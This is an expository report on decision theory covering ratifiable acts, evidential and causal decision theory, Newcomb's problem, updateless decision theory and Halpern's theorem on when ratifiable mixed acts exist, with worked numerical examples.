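# Ratifiable acts and updateless policies when a choice is evidence about the world

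## What are ratifiable acts, evidential dependence and updateless policies?

Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should take, given what she believes and wants. The usual answer is the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, she puts a number on its outcome in each possible state of the world, multiplies each number by a probability and adds up the products. The probabilities have to vary with the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail the exam, and concludes that he should not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying would make a pass more likely.

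Studying raises the probability of a pass because it helps to bring the pass about. But one event can also raise the probability of another merely by being a sign of it. Someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and sees heads should become more confident of heads on the next toss, although the first toss does nothing to the second. (If she began by thinking every bias equally likely, her probability goes from 1/2 to 2/3.)

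Decision theorists disagree about what an agent should do when her own act is a sign of this sort, and this report covers two proposals. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best to an agent who assumes she will perform it, and some philosophers hold that one should choose only ratifiable acts. An *updateless* procedure picks the plan with the highest expected value in advance, then follows it without re-evaluating it based on what the agent later observes.

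### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who thought of it. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he forecast that she would one-box. She knows all of this.

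| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on performing them. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks them by the value of what they would bring about, holding fixed whatever the agent cannot affect. Write *u(a, s)* for the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. The two values of an act are then

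EDT: V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

where the states in the second formula must be facts outside the agent's influence, such as the opaque box's being full or empty. CDT has several other formulations. Robert Stalnaker suggested in 1972, in a letter to David Lewis, that the agent should weight each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I did *a*, *s* would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion in 1978. The versions agree about Newcomb's problem.

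Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, use a variant in which the predictor is only 75% accurate. Taking dollars as utilities, the EDT values are

V(one-boxing) = 0.75 × $1,000,000 + 0.25 × $0 = $750,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.25 × $1,001,000 + 0.75 × $1,000 = $251,000

so an agent who follows EDT takes one box. For CDT, let *q* be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Her choice cannot alter what is in the box, so the same *q* goes into both calculations:

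U(one-boxing) = $1,000,000 × q

U(two-boxing) = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000

Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of *q*, and therefore whatever the box contains. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect this comparison. It makes little difference to EDT's recommendation either, because EDT favors one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%, the point where its values for the two choices are equal.

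Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who finds her million would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes. Howard Sobel argued that this holds even if the predictor is certain to be right.

### Dependence without causation

*Evidential dependence* separates the two theories. It occurs when the probability of some state changes with the supposed choice, although the choice does not cause the state. It can arise from a predictor or from a common cause, such as a medical condition that produces both a tempting habit and a later illness. The habit is then evidence of the later illness but does not cause it.

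Similarity between agents is a third source of evidential dependence. The standard case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, who each choose in isolation whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose an agent's twin is 90% likely to do whatever she does. She expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 conditional on cooperating and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 conditional on defecting, so EDT favours cooperation. CDT holds fixed the probability *p* that her twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so CDT favours defection at every *p*. The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place.

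Cooper and Oesterheld's team describe such links with a *dependence function*, which maps the agent's way of choosing to the behaviour of whatever depends on it. For the 75% predictor, the function gives a 0.75 probability that he fills the box if the agent is sure to one-box, and 0.25 if she is sure to two-box.

### Jeffrey's test

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) ranked acts by V, partly because he wanted a theory free of causal notions. Because of Newcomb's problem, he came to believe that the act with the highest V is not always the one to choose, as Skyrms recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990). In the second edition (1983), Jeffrey kept his framework and added a test. The agent should pick the option that will look best to "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen" (quoted in Halpern's *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, 2018).

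The idea is that an agent learns something from her own decision. Once she decides to one-box, she has good evidence that the million is there. If she reconsiders her options with this evidence, she finds that taking both boxes would get her the million and the thousand, so her decision gives her a reason to wish she had decided otherwise.

Jeffrey stated the test only in words. The formal definition that Halpern adopts comes from a 1984 paper by William Harper. An act is a function from states to outcomes, so that *a(s)* is what the agent gets by doing *a* in state *s*. Act *a* is ratifiable if, for every available act *a′*,

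Σₛ Pr(s | a) · u(a(s)) ≥ Σₛ Pr(s | a) · u(a′(s))

Both sides use the same probabilities, Pr(s | a). The left side is the EDT value of *a*. The right side is the value that *a′* would have if the agent did it while believing what she would believe on the supposition that she does *a*. This is not in general the EDT value of *a′*, which would need Pr(s | a′). Skyrms stresses that the definition needs both Jeffrey's framework, which supplies the probabilities of states conditional on acts, and Leonard Savage's older framework, which supplies the division between acts and the states that they cannot influence.

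With the 75% predictor, the test takes two lines:

Suppose one-boxing: one-boxing is worth $750,000, two-boxing 0.75 × $1,001,000 + 0.25 × $1,000 = $751,000. It fails.

Suppose two-boxing: two-boxing is worth $251,000, one-boxing 0.25 × $1,000,000 = $250,000. It passes.

Set out as a table, the four numbers make it easier to see what each rule compares.

| Value of | supposing she one-boxes | supposing she two-boxes |
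|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| Two-boxing | $751,000 | $251,000 |

An agent who follows EDT compares the top left entry with the bottom right one. An agent who tests for ratifiability compares the entries within a column. An agent who follows CDT averages the two columns, weighting them by her current probabilities of one-boxing and two-boxing, and compares the entries in the resulting column. Since two-boxing is $1,000 better in both columns, it is better in any weighted average of them, so CDT and the ratifiability test agree in this problem.

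An act can also maximise causal expected utility without being ratifiable. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* discusses a choice between a white box and a black one. The agent thinks it 50% likely that the white box contains $1,000,000 and otherwise expects it to contain $1, so opening it has an expected payoff of $500,000.50, far more than the black box could hold. Opening the white box therefore maximises causal expected utility by her present probabilities. But choosing it would reveal that the predictor has almost certainly put $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black, so the choice is not ratifiable. In the early 1980s, a popular response to cases like this was to add ratifiability to CDT as an extra constraint, although Jeffrey had introduced it to bring an evidential theory closer to causal verdicts.

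The test does not rank acts, and more than one can pass it. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges matters so that she gets a reward if he is right. The reward is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, and she gets nothing if he is wrong. Supposing she does the first act, she would lose 1 by switching, and supposing she does the second, she would lose 2. Both acts are therefore ratifiable, although the second is clearly better for her.

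### Mixed acts and policies

In other problems, no simple act is ratifiable. In one of Halpern's examples, an agent must take either a red box or a blue one, and a predictor who is hardly ever wrong has hidden $1,000 in the box he expects her to leave. Whichever box she supposes she will take, she prefers the other.

Matters change if she has a randomising device and can perform a *mixed act*, which selects among the simple or "pure" acts with set probabilities. Say that she takes the red box with probability 0.6, and that the predictor matches her odds, so that the money is in the blue box with probability 0.6. Her mixed act is worth 0.6 × $400 + 0.4 × $600 = $480, while simply taking the blue box would be worth $600, so the mixture is not ratifiable. At a probability of 0.5 the money is equally likely to be in either box. Every act, pure or mixed, is then worth $500, nothing beats the even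 mixture, and it is ratifiable. (Mixing rescues ratifiability in general only under certain conditions, which Halpern's existence theorem sets out.)

A *policy* gives the probability of each act for each observation the agent might make, so it is more general than a mixed act. Suppose an agent watches someone draw balls without replacement from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, she must state a probability of red. One policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 if the first ball was red, and 5/9 if it was white. When only one observation is possible, as in Newcomb's problem, a policy is the same as a mixed act.

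### Judging a plan before the choice

An agent can assess a policy before observing anything, by asking how well she would do overall if she adopted it. Philosophers and economists call this the *ex ante* standpoint. Cooper and colleagues define a policy's ex ante expected utility as the expected utility conditional on that policy, where everything that depends on the agent varies with the policy. The *ex ante optimal policy* is the one with the highest ex ante expected utility.

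For the 75% predictor the calculation is short. Let *p* be the probability with which the agent one-boxes. If the predictor's response to a mixture is the corresponding mixture of his responses to the pure acts, the opaque box is full with probability 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*. She also collects the visible $1,000 with probability 1 − *p*. Altogether:

E(p) = $1,000,000 × (0.25 + 0.5p) + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $251,000 + $499,000 × p

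This is highest at *p* = 1, so the best plan is to one-box for certain, with an expected payoff of $750,000. The ratifiability test gives the opposite answer. Whatever *p* she supposes, the probability that the box is full stays fixed at 0.25 + 0.5*p* while she compares her options, so two-boxing adds $1,000 and only *p* = 0 passes the test.

The words "conditional on that policy" matter because judging policies from an earlier time does not by itself lead to one-boxing. An agent could also rank policies by their causal effects. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the result would then depend on when she judges and how the predictor works. If he bases his forecast on her DNA at birth, a causal assessment made at any time after her birth still favours two-boxing, since no policy she adopts can change the forecast. Their own definition is evidential, and "ex ante optimal policy" always has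 that sense below.

Causal decision theorists can grant that, from the earlier standpoint, a rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box. They can still maintain that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes, because they treat the value of a disposition and the rationality of the act it produces as separate questions.

### Updateless decision theory

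The proposal to act on the earlier judgement even after the moment has come has several forerunners. Soares and Fallenstein mention David Gauthier, who advocated choosing among global policies in 1994, and a 2010 procedure by Christopher Meacham. Wei Dai set out the version now called "updateless" in a post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the later discussion took place. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that the name came later.

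In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) sought a theory less prone to paradox than existing ones. He drew partly on ideas from the forum, where Eliezer Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory" was a frequent topic although Yudkowsky had not yet published it. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, which knows its own source code, receives an input X containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. The consequences of returning Y include what happens in every program that runs S on X or runs something logically equivalent to S. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by running the agent's algorithm, the output "one box" determines both the predictor's forecast and the agent's act.

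Dai's second departure is in how the algorithm treats its input. An ordinary Bayesian who observes X sets the probability of every world incompatible with X to zero and rescales the rest. Dai's algorithm skips this step and keeps giving weight to possibilities that X would seem to exclude, provided that its output makes a difference there. This changes the verdict in his first worked example, counterfactual mugging, where an agent must decide whether to hand over $100 because of what a predictor would have done had a coin landed the other way. Often the verdict stays the same, as in the urn case above, which is also Dai's. There the plan with the best average score is the one a Bayesian would reach by updating on each ball.

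Soares and Fallenstein use a case of blackmail to illustrate what goes wrong with updating. A wealthy artificial agent trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict its behaviour perfectly from its source code has written a computer virus that would cost him and the agent at least $150 million each, and that can be stopped only if the agent pays $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that follows CDT pays. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. He would not have released it if the agent's policy had been to refuse. CDT recommends building an agent that refuses if the choice is made before the researcher has obtained the code, but recommends paying after the release. An updateless agent avoids this problem by first finding the best map from observations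 to acts, and then taking the act that the map assigns to what it has observed.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for a revised version, which Dai had described in 2010. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the algorithm computes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where *E* runs over the ways that events might unfold, *U(E)* is the utility of each, and *M(f, E)* is the weight that *E* receives if the algorithm implements *f*. It takes the mapping *f\** with the highest total and, on receiving input X, returns *f\*(X)*. The input plays no part in the calculation of *f\**. In Dai's original post the algorithm looked for the best output to the particular input that it had received; in the revision it optimises the whole mapping at once.

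An agent who tests for ratifiability therefore judges an act at the moment of choice, while an updateless agent judges a plan in advance. Suppose that the agent with the 75% predictor considers raising her probability of one-boxing by one percentage point. At the moment of choice, she counts only the $10 she expects to lose by sometimes leaving the visible $1,000 behind. In advance, she also counts the half-percentage-point increase in the probability that the opaque box is full, which is worth $5,000. The two judgements differ by this $5,000, which is the contribution of evidential dependence. If the predictor filled the box on the toss of a fair coin, that contribution would be zero, and she would favour two-boxing on either judgement. The two judgements can also agree when there is dependence: with the nice demon, the second act is both the best plan in advance and ratifiable. The difficulty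 is to say when the best plan will also be ratifiable, and whether an agent should give up the plan or the test when it is not.

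## When is a ratifiable act guaranteed to exist?

In Halpern's case of the red and blue boxes, a predictor, assumed for now to be infallible, hides $1,000 in the box he expects the agent not to take. Neither pure act is ratifiable, but the even mixture of the two is.

To see why no other mixture will do, let the agent set her randomising device to any number α from 0 to 1, so that it picks the red box with probability α. The predictor can foresee the setting but not the pick, and he puts the money in the blue box with probability α. On the supposition that she chooses that setting,

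taking red is worth $1,000 × (1 − α)

taking blue is worth $1,000 × α

| Supposed setting α | Red | Blue | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | red |
| 0.25 | $750 | $250 | red |
| 0.5 | $500 | $500 | all equal |
| 0.75 | $250 | $750 | blue |
| 1 | $0 | $1,000 | blue |

At any setting other than 1/2, one of the boxes is worth more than the mixture, so the even mixture is the only ratifiable act. It remains ratifiable even if the predictor makes mistakes. If he is right about each box with probability *r*, the money is in the blue box with probability *r*α + (1 − *r*)(1 − α), which equals 1/2 at α = 1/2 for every *r*.

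*Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (Harper, 1986) uses such mixtures to defend the requirement that a rational choice be ratifiable. Its main case is Death in Damascus, which Harper and Gibbard introduced in the 1970s. The agent can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts her very well, waits in the city where he expects to find her. Harper gives meeting Death a utility of −100 and escaping him 0. Neither city is ratifiable, but going to each with probability 1/2 is, and has an expected utility of −50.

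Harper also answered Reed Richter, who thought such cases favoured evidential decision theory. In Richter's example, two partners each choose A or B without communicating, and the agent expects her partner to choose as she does. Each gets 10 if both choose A, 100 if they choose differently, and −1,000 if both choose B. Richter said she should choose A. But A is not ratifiable, because on the supposition that both choose A, she would get 100 by switching. Harper replied by letting her choose A with probability *x* and assuming her partner uses the same odds. A is then worth 100 − 90*x* and B is worth 1,100*x* − 1,000. The two are equal at *x* ≈ 0.924, where each is worth about 16.8. The mixture is therefore ratifiable and worth more than the 10 she would get from A.

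### Halpern's theorem

These examples don't show whether a suitable mixture always exists. In 1990, Skyrms called the existence of ratifiable acts a "delicate" question and suggested conditions for it without proving a theorem. Halpern proved in 2018 that a ratifiable act exists if there are finitely many states, outcomes and pure acts, and if mixed acts meet two conditions.

The first condition, (3) in Halpern's numbering, is that randomising is free. In every state *s*,

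(αa + (1 − α)a′)(s) = α a(s) + (1 − α) a′(s)

The right-hand side is a lottery that gives the agent the outcome of *a* with probability α and the outcome of *a′* otherwise. The utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The condition fails if, in some state, both acts would yield $1,000 but an agent who tossed a coin to choose between them would get nothing.

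The second condition, Halpern's (4), concerns what a mixed act is evidence of:

Pr(s | αa + (1 − α)a′) = α Pr(s | a) + (1 − α) Pr(s | a′)

The probability of a state given a mixture must equal the average of its probabilities given the pure acts, weighted by each act's probability in the mixture. This is the *blending condition*. It held in the two-box case because the predictor matched the agent's odds. Harper had described it in words and noted that it can fail. Halpern calls it reasonable but "nontrivial".

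If both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that at least one act, pure or mixed, is ratifiable. It uses only the probabilities of states conditional on acts, so it does not require the agent to have probabilities for her own acts, an idea some decision theorists reject.

There is a close connection with game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only her own. Write G(i, j) for the value of pure act *j* on the supposition of pure act *i*. (For the 75% predictor in Newcomb's problem, these were the four entries in the table of values given earlier.) If a mixture *x* gives act *i* the probability xᵢ, then under Halpern's two conditions the value of a mixture *y* on the supposition of *x* is

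g(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ yⱼ G(i, j)

The same formula gives a player's expected payoff when she plays *y* against an opponent who plays *x*. A ratifiable act is a strategy that is a best reply to itself, so two players who both used it would be in equilibrium. John Nash showed that equilibria always exist if players can randomise, and Halpern's proof closely resembles his.

### How the proof works

Halpern relies on a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. Let X be a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set of points in *n*-dimensional space, where "convex" means that X contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Let *f* be a rule that assigns to each point *x* of X a non-empty, convex set *f(x)* of points in X. If *f* has a "closed graph", a form of continuity explained below, then some point *x* belongs to its own *f(x)*. Such a point is called a fixed point of *f*.

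To apply this to choices, Halpern represents a mixture of *n* pure acts as a list of *n* probabilities that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is X, which is a line segment when there are two acts and a triangle when there are three. X is closed and bounded because there are finitely many pure acts, and convex because a mixture of two mixtures is itself a mixture.

For *f* he takes the best-response function. On the supposition that the agent performs *x*, each act *y* has the value

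g(x, y) = Σₛ Pr(s | x) · u(y(s))

and *f(x)* is the set of all acts that make this value as high as possible. An act *x* is ratifiable exactly when it is among its own best responses, so the task is to show that *f* has a fixed point.

A best response always exists because *g* is continuous in *y*, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a maximum. The set of best responses is convex because randomising carries no penalty. If *y* and *y′* are tied for best, the value of any mixture of them is an average of their equal values, so the mixture is also a best response.

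The graph is closed if *y* is a best response to *x* whenever a sequence of supposed acts x₁, x₂, … approaches *x* and a sequence of best responses yₙ to each xₙ approaches *y*. This holds if *g* is continuous. For every rival *z* and every *n*, g(xₙ, yₙ) is at least g(xₙ, z), so in the limit g(x, y) is at least g(x, z). Halpern uses the blending condition to establish continuity, because it makes Pr(s | x) change smoothly with *x*. All of Kakutani's requirements are now met, so a ratifiable act exists.

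The argument for the two-box case can be shown on a graph with the supposed α on the horizontal axis and the best responses on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. To the left of 1/2 the best response is 1, meaning red for certain, and to the right it is 0. At 1/2 every response is best, so a vertical line joins the two levels. The diagonal, where the response equals the supposed act, has to cross this line at height 1/2. Without the vertical line, the diagonal could pass between the two levels without meeting either.

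### Continuous dependence is enough

The blending condition is stronger than the proof requires. It makes the probability of each state a linear function of the odds, but the closed-graph step uses only continuity. Suppose the predictor cannot read the setting of the agent's device, so he runs a copy of it twice. He puts the money in the blue box if both runs come out red, and in the red box otherwise. If the device picks red with probability α, the money is in the blue box with probability α². At α = 1/2 this is 1/4, whereas the blending condition would require 1/2. Red is now worth $1,000 × (1 − α²) and blue $1,000 × α², so the new ratifiable mixture is at α ≈ 0.707, where the two are equal.

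With only two acts, red and blue, a ratifiable act must exist if the difference between their values changes continuously with α. Suppose neither pure act is ratifiable. Then red is better than blue at α = 0 and worse at α = 1, so the difference must be zero somewhere in between, and the mixed act at that point is ratifiable. Kakutani's theorem extends this reasoning to any finite number of acts.

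Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), give a version of the result for sequences of choices. Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn from rewards. In their "Newcomblike decision processes", an agent moves among finitely many situations and chooses from finitely many actions in each. The rewards and the next situation may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In one of their examples, other drivers cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they learn that cars of its type are timid, so a policy of careful driving affects the journey in ways that no single careful manoeuvre does.

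They call a policy "strongly ratifiable" if, in each situation, it selects only actions with the highest expected future reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Their theorem is that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy. The proof again uses Kakutani's theorem. The best responses to a policy are the policies that select only top-valued actions in each situation, and they form a convex set because any mixture of top-valued actions is also top-valued. (Whether a learner would ever arrive at such a policy is a separate matter.)

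Bell and colleagues expect continuity to hold in many realistic cases. Even an observer with access to a program's source code may be unable to work out its exact action probabilities, but he can estimate them by running the program many times. A tiny change in the probabilities only slightly changes what his samples are likely to show, so his reaction depends continuously on the policy.

### Predictors who react to randomising

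Without continuity, a ratifiable act may not exist. In Halpern's example, the predictor treats the two pure acts as before, but puts the money in the red box whenever he foresees that the agent will randomise. Randomising is still free. If she supposes that she will choose any mixture that takes red with a probability α below 1, the red box is worth $1,000 and the mixture only $1,000 × α, so she would rather take red outright. But if she supposes that she will take red outright, the money is in the blue box, so she would rather take blue. So no act, pure or mixed, is ratifiable.

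No setting is ratifiable here only because the prediction changes abruptly at α = 1. When α is 0.999 the money is certainly in the red box, and when α is 1 it is certainly in the blue box. A predictor who relied on samples could not make so sharp a distinction. Suppose he runs the device 100 times and uses the blue box only if all 100 runs come out red. The ratifiable setting is then the α at which α¹⁰⁰ = 1/2, or about 0.993. With more samples this setting moves closer to 1, and with a predictor who detects every trace of randomness it no longer exists. Even then, the agent can choose a setting that is almost ratifiable. At α = 0.999 her mixture is worth $999 and the best alternative is worth $1,000, so her incentive to switch is only a dollar.

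Opponents who optimise can also produce sudden jumps. Harper considers a version of Death in Damascus in which staying is worth 5 more than before, perhaps because the agent can visit her mother. He treats it as a zero-sum game and recommends the even mixture, which guarantees −47.5 wherever Death goes. But suppose Death knows her odds and goes where she is more likely to be. At any odds other than even, she can be sure where he is and would rather be in the other city. At even odds, Death has no preference. If he then tosses a fair coin, staying is worth −45 and leaving −50, so the even mixture is not ratifiable either. It would be ratifiable only if Death broke the tie by going to Damascus with probability 0.525. Death uses those odds in an equilibrium of the game, but a predictor who breaks ties in his own way need not. If he matched her odds instead, as the blending condition requires,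 the ratifiable act would be to stay with probability 0.525.

The blending condition can also fail without a predictor. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, makes this point under the heading "Mixed Acts: No Panacea". In his example, Andy Egan's Murder Lesion, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Killing him would be worth 10, shooting and missing −10, and refraining 0. In her population, 30% have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes them miss. Among people with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she has the lesion is 0.75 if she shoots and 0.125 if she refrains.

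Given that she shoots, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.75 = −5, so she would rather refrain. Given that she refrains, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.125 = 7.5, so she would rather shoot. If the blending condition held, she could shoot with probability 0.6. The probability of the lesion would then be 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, and shooting would be worth 10 − 20 × 0.5 = 0, the same as refraining, so this mixture would be ratifiable.

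But handing the decision to a coin may not be evidence about her brain. In that case, the probability of the lesion stays at 0.3 whatever the odds on the coin. Shooting is then worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4, and a mixture that shoots with probability *p* is worth 4*p*. Shooting outright is better than every such mixture, so none is ratifiable.

Joyce's case shows why the blending condition must be stated carefully. Halpern says one can view it as the assumption that randomising has no evidential value. But in Murder Lesion the condition fails because randomising has no evidential value in the ordinary sense. The condition requires a mixture to carry the evidence of its component acts, in proportion to their probabilities. This is plausible for a predictor who foresees the agent's odds and matches them, but much less plausible for a common cause that works through her nerve or her desires, because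 a coin may bypass both. Skyrms had suggested in a note that a ratifiable act would exist if random strategies were free and uncorrelated with the states. Taken literally, this requirement is too weak, because Murder Lesion with an independent coin meets it and still has no ratifiable act.

Skyrms also mentions that a predictor might foresee how the randomisation will turn out, and Cooper and colleagues give an example. An agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or she may decline. The predictor has already run a simulation of her. If the simulation took a box, he put $3 in the other one, and if it declined, he put $3 in a box at random. When the agent and the simulation randomise independently, taking each box half the time earns her an average of $0.50 and is ratifiable. But if their random draws always match, any box she takes is empty, so mixing between the boxes loses $1 every time.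 Declining is then the ex ante optimal policy, but it is not ratifiable, because on the supposition that she declines, each box is worth $0.50. (This leaves aside the possibility that she is herself the simulation.) The even mixture is not ratifiable either, since taking box 1 outright would be worth $0.50 while the mixture is worth −$1. Halpern's first condition fails in this case, because what the mixture yields in a given state is no longer the average of what its components yield there.

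### When randomising has a cost

Richter observed in 1984 that even a tiny charge for randomising removes the ratifiable act. Suppose the agent with the red and blue boxes must pay a fee ε, perhaps a cent, to use her device. If she supposes that she will choose the even mixture, each box is worth $500 and the mixture $500 − ε, so taking either box outright is better. If she supposes any other mixture, one of the pure acts is again worth more than the mixture, and the pure acts fail as before. In the proof, both pure acts are still best responses to the even mixture, but the mixtures between them are not, so the set of best responses is no longer convex. On the graph, only the two end points of the vertical line remain.

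The mixture is so fragile because it is not strictly better than its rivals. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard discusses equilibria of this sort, in which a player's strategy is a best response but not the only one. He finds them strange because if a mixture is rational by the standard of expected utility, so are each of the moves it might select and any other lottery among those moves.

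Arif Ahmed used the fee in a 2014 objection to causal decision theory (CDT). *Dicing with death* recounts his scenario, in which the agent facing Death can pay a small sum to let a coin choose her city, and Death cannot predict how the coin will land. Paying cuts her chance of dying from nearly 1 to 1/2, yet CDT seems to advise against it. If she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, she already gives herself an even chance of surviving in Damascus, so she would be paying for the coin without improving her chance. For the same reason, the toss is not ratifiable. Neither city is ratifiable either.

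Halpern compares these cases with rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Suppose instead that a player loses ε whenever she randomises. Whatever her opponent's strategy, a mixture's average payoff before this penalty is no higher than that of the best pure move in it, so she does better by simply making that move. (Halpern has her play the move that beats her opponent's most likely move, but this is not always best. Against an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time, scissors 39% and paper 21%, paper earns an average of 0.01 and rock 0.18.) Neither player will therefore randomise in equilibrium, and since there is no equilibrium in pure moves, the game has no equilibrium. The same argument shows that an agent has no ratifiable act if her opponent is a twin who uses the same strategy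 as she does.

In earlier work with Rafael Pass, *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), Halpern showed that the equilibrium can disappear even if randomising does not itself reduce a player's payoff, provided that computing the best mixture does. For example, a player might get 10,000 steps of computation free and have her payoff reduced for any beyond that. An earlier version, *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), explains why this matters in rock-paper-scissors. A player with a fair coin could toss it twice and play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, scissors on tails then heads, and start again on two tails. This gives each move an equal chance, but there is no limit on how many tosses it might take. With a fixed number of tosses, she can get close to probabilities of 1/3 but cannot reach them, because every probability she can produce is a whole number divided by a power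 of two.

This problem comes from an extra charge for mixing itself, not from costs in general. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists, under some technical conditions, if the cost of a mixture is the weighted average of the costs of its components. Suppose the agent must pay $10 to open the red box but nothing to use her device. Red is then worth $990 − $1,000α and blue $1,000α, so the mixture with α = 0.495 is ratifiable.

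Even with such a charge, a player may be able to find an act that is almost ratifiable. *Algorithmic Rationality* recommends looking for a strategy from which nobody could gain more than a small amount by deviating, and an agent could relax ratifiability in the same way. With a one-cent fee, the even mixture of boxes is worth one cent less than the best alternative, so someone who ignores differences of that size could still choose it.

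### Infinitely many acts

Finally, Halpern assumes that there are finitely many states, outcomes and pure acts. A game with no predictor shows why some restriction is necessary. The agent names a whole number *n* and receives *n* units of utility. Whatever number she supposes she will name, *n* + 1 would be better, so no number is ratifiable. Randomising over finitely many numbers does not help, because naming any number above the average is better than the mixture. The best-response function therefore assigns an empty set to each of these acts, and Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

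The problem can arise without large payoffs. If naming *n* paid 1 − 1/*n*, no payoff would exceed 1, but *n* + 1 would still be better than *n*. The agent could then get as close to 1 as she liked by naming a large enough number. The original game has no such limit to approach, because whatever number she names, other numbers pay more by arbitrarily large amounts.

These games have no best act under either evidential or causal expected utility. In the two-box case without a device, by contrast, an agent who follows EDT finds both boxes equally good and may take either.

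### What to do if no act is ratifiable

Harper's rule is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest causal expected utility. He called cases with no ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and was content for causal decision theory to recommend nothing in them. He insisted on ratifiability because committing to an unratifiable act gives an agent evidence that the commitment is irrational.

This would be a small gap in the theory if almost every problem offered a usable mixture. Harper argues that mixtures are easy to obtain. An agent in Death in Damascus who leans towards one city finds the other more attractive, so she ends up equally inclined to each. If someone then forced her to choose, she would go to each city with probability 1/2, without needing an external coin.

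Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, rejects Harper's verdict. He argues that some choices are still plainly rational for agents who cannot randomise because their world is deterministic, or who face a heavy penalty for randomising. Halpern also rejects the verdict, because randomising takes mental effort and so a penalty for it is not unusual. Cooper and colleagues note that an agent who follows CDT and cannot randomise at all may have no ratifiable policies, or only ones that are certain to lose money. Joyce adds that an agent can often toss a coin and then disregard the result, so choosing to randomise does not settle what she will do.

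One response is to drop the ratifiability requirement when no act meets it. Skyrms says that a deliberator who sees in advance that no act is ratifiable may as well choose the act with the highest current expected utility and accept the regret she anticipates. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, goes further, arguing that being unratifiable never by itself makes an act impermissible.

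In this article, Joyce uses a version of Murder Lesion in which a miss is worth −30. The agent is then indifferent between shooting and refraining when she thinks she is 25% likely to have the lesion, and Joyce thinks a careful deliberator will reach that state before acting. She knows she will regret shooting, because the decision will make the lesion seem more likely. But that regret would be warranted only if she really had the lesion, and regret at refraining would be warranted if she did not. By her current probabilities, if she shoots, there is a 25% chance that she does 30 worse than if she had refrained. If she refrains, there is a 75% chance that she does 10 worse than if she had shot. The expected loss is 7.5 either way, so Joyce concludes that the agent may shoot, refrain or toss a coin.

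He does allow that future regret can be a reason against an act. For example, suppose an expert tells someone about to eat a very hot pepper that she will bitterly regret it. The warning tells her something about the pepper, so it lowers the value she assigns to eating it. The agent in Murder Lesion learns nothing new when she foresees her regret, because she already took the link between shooting and the lesion into account when she arrived at 25%. Lowering the value of shooting further because it is unratifiable would count the same consideration twice.

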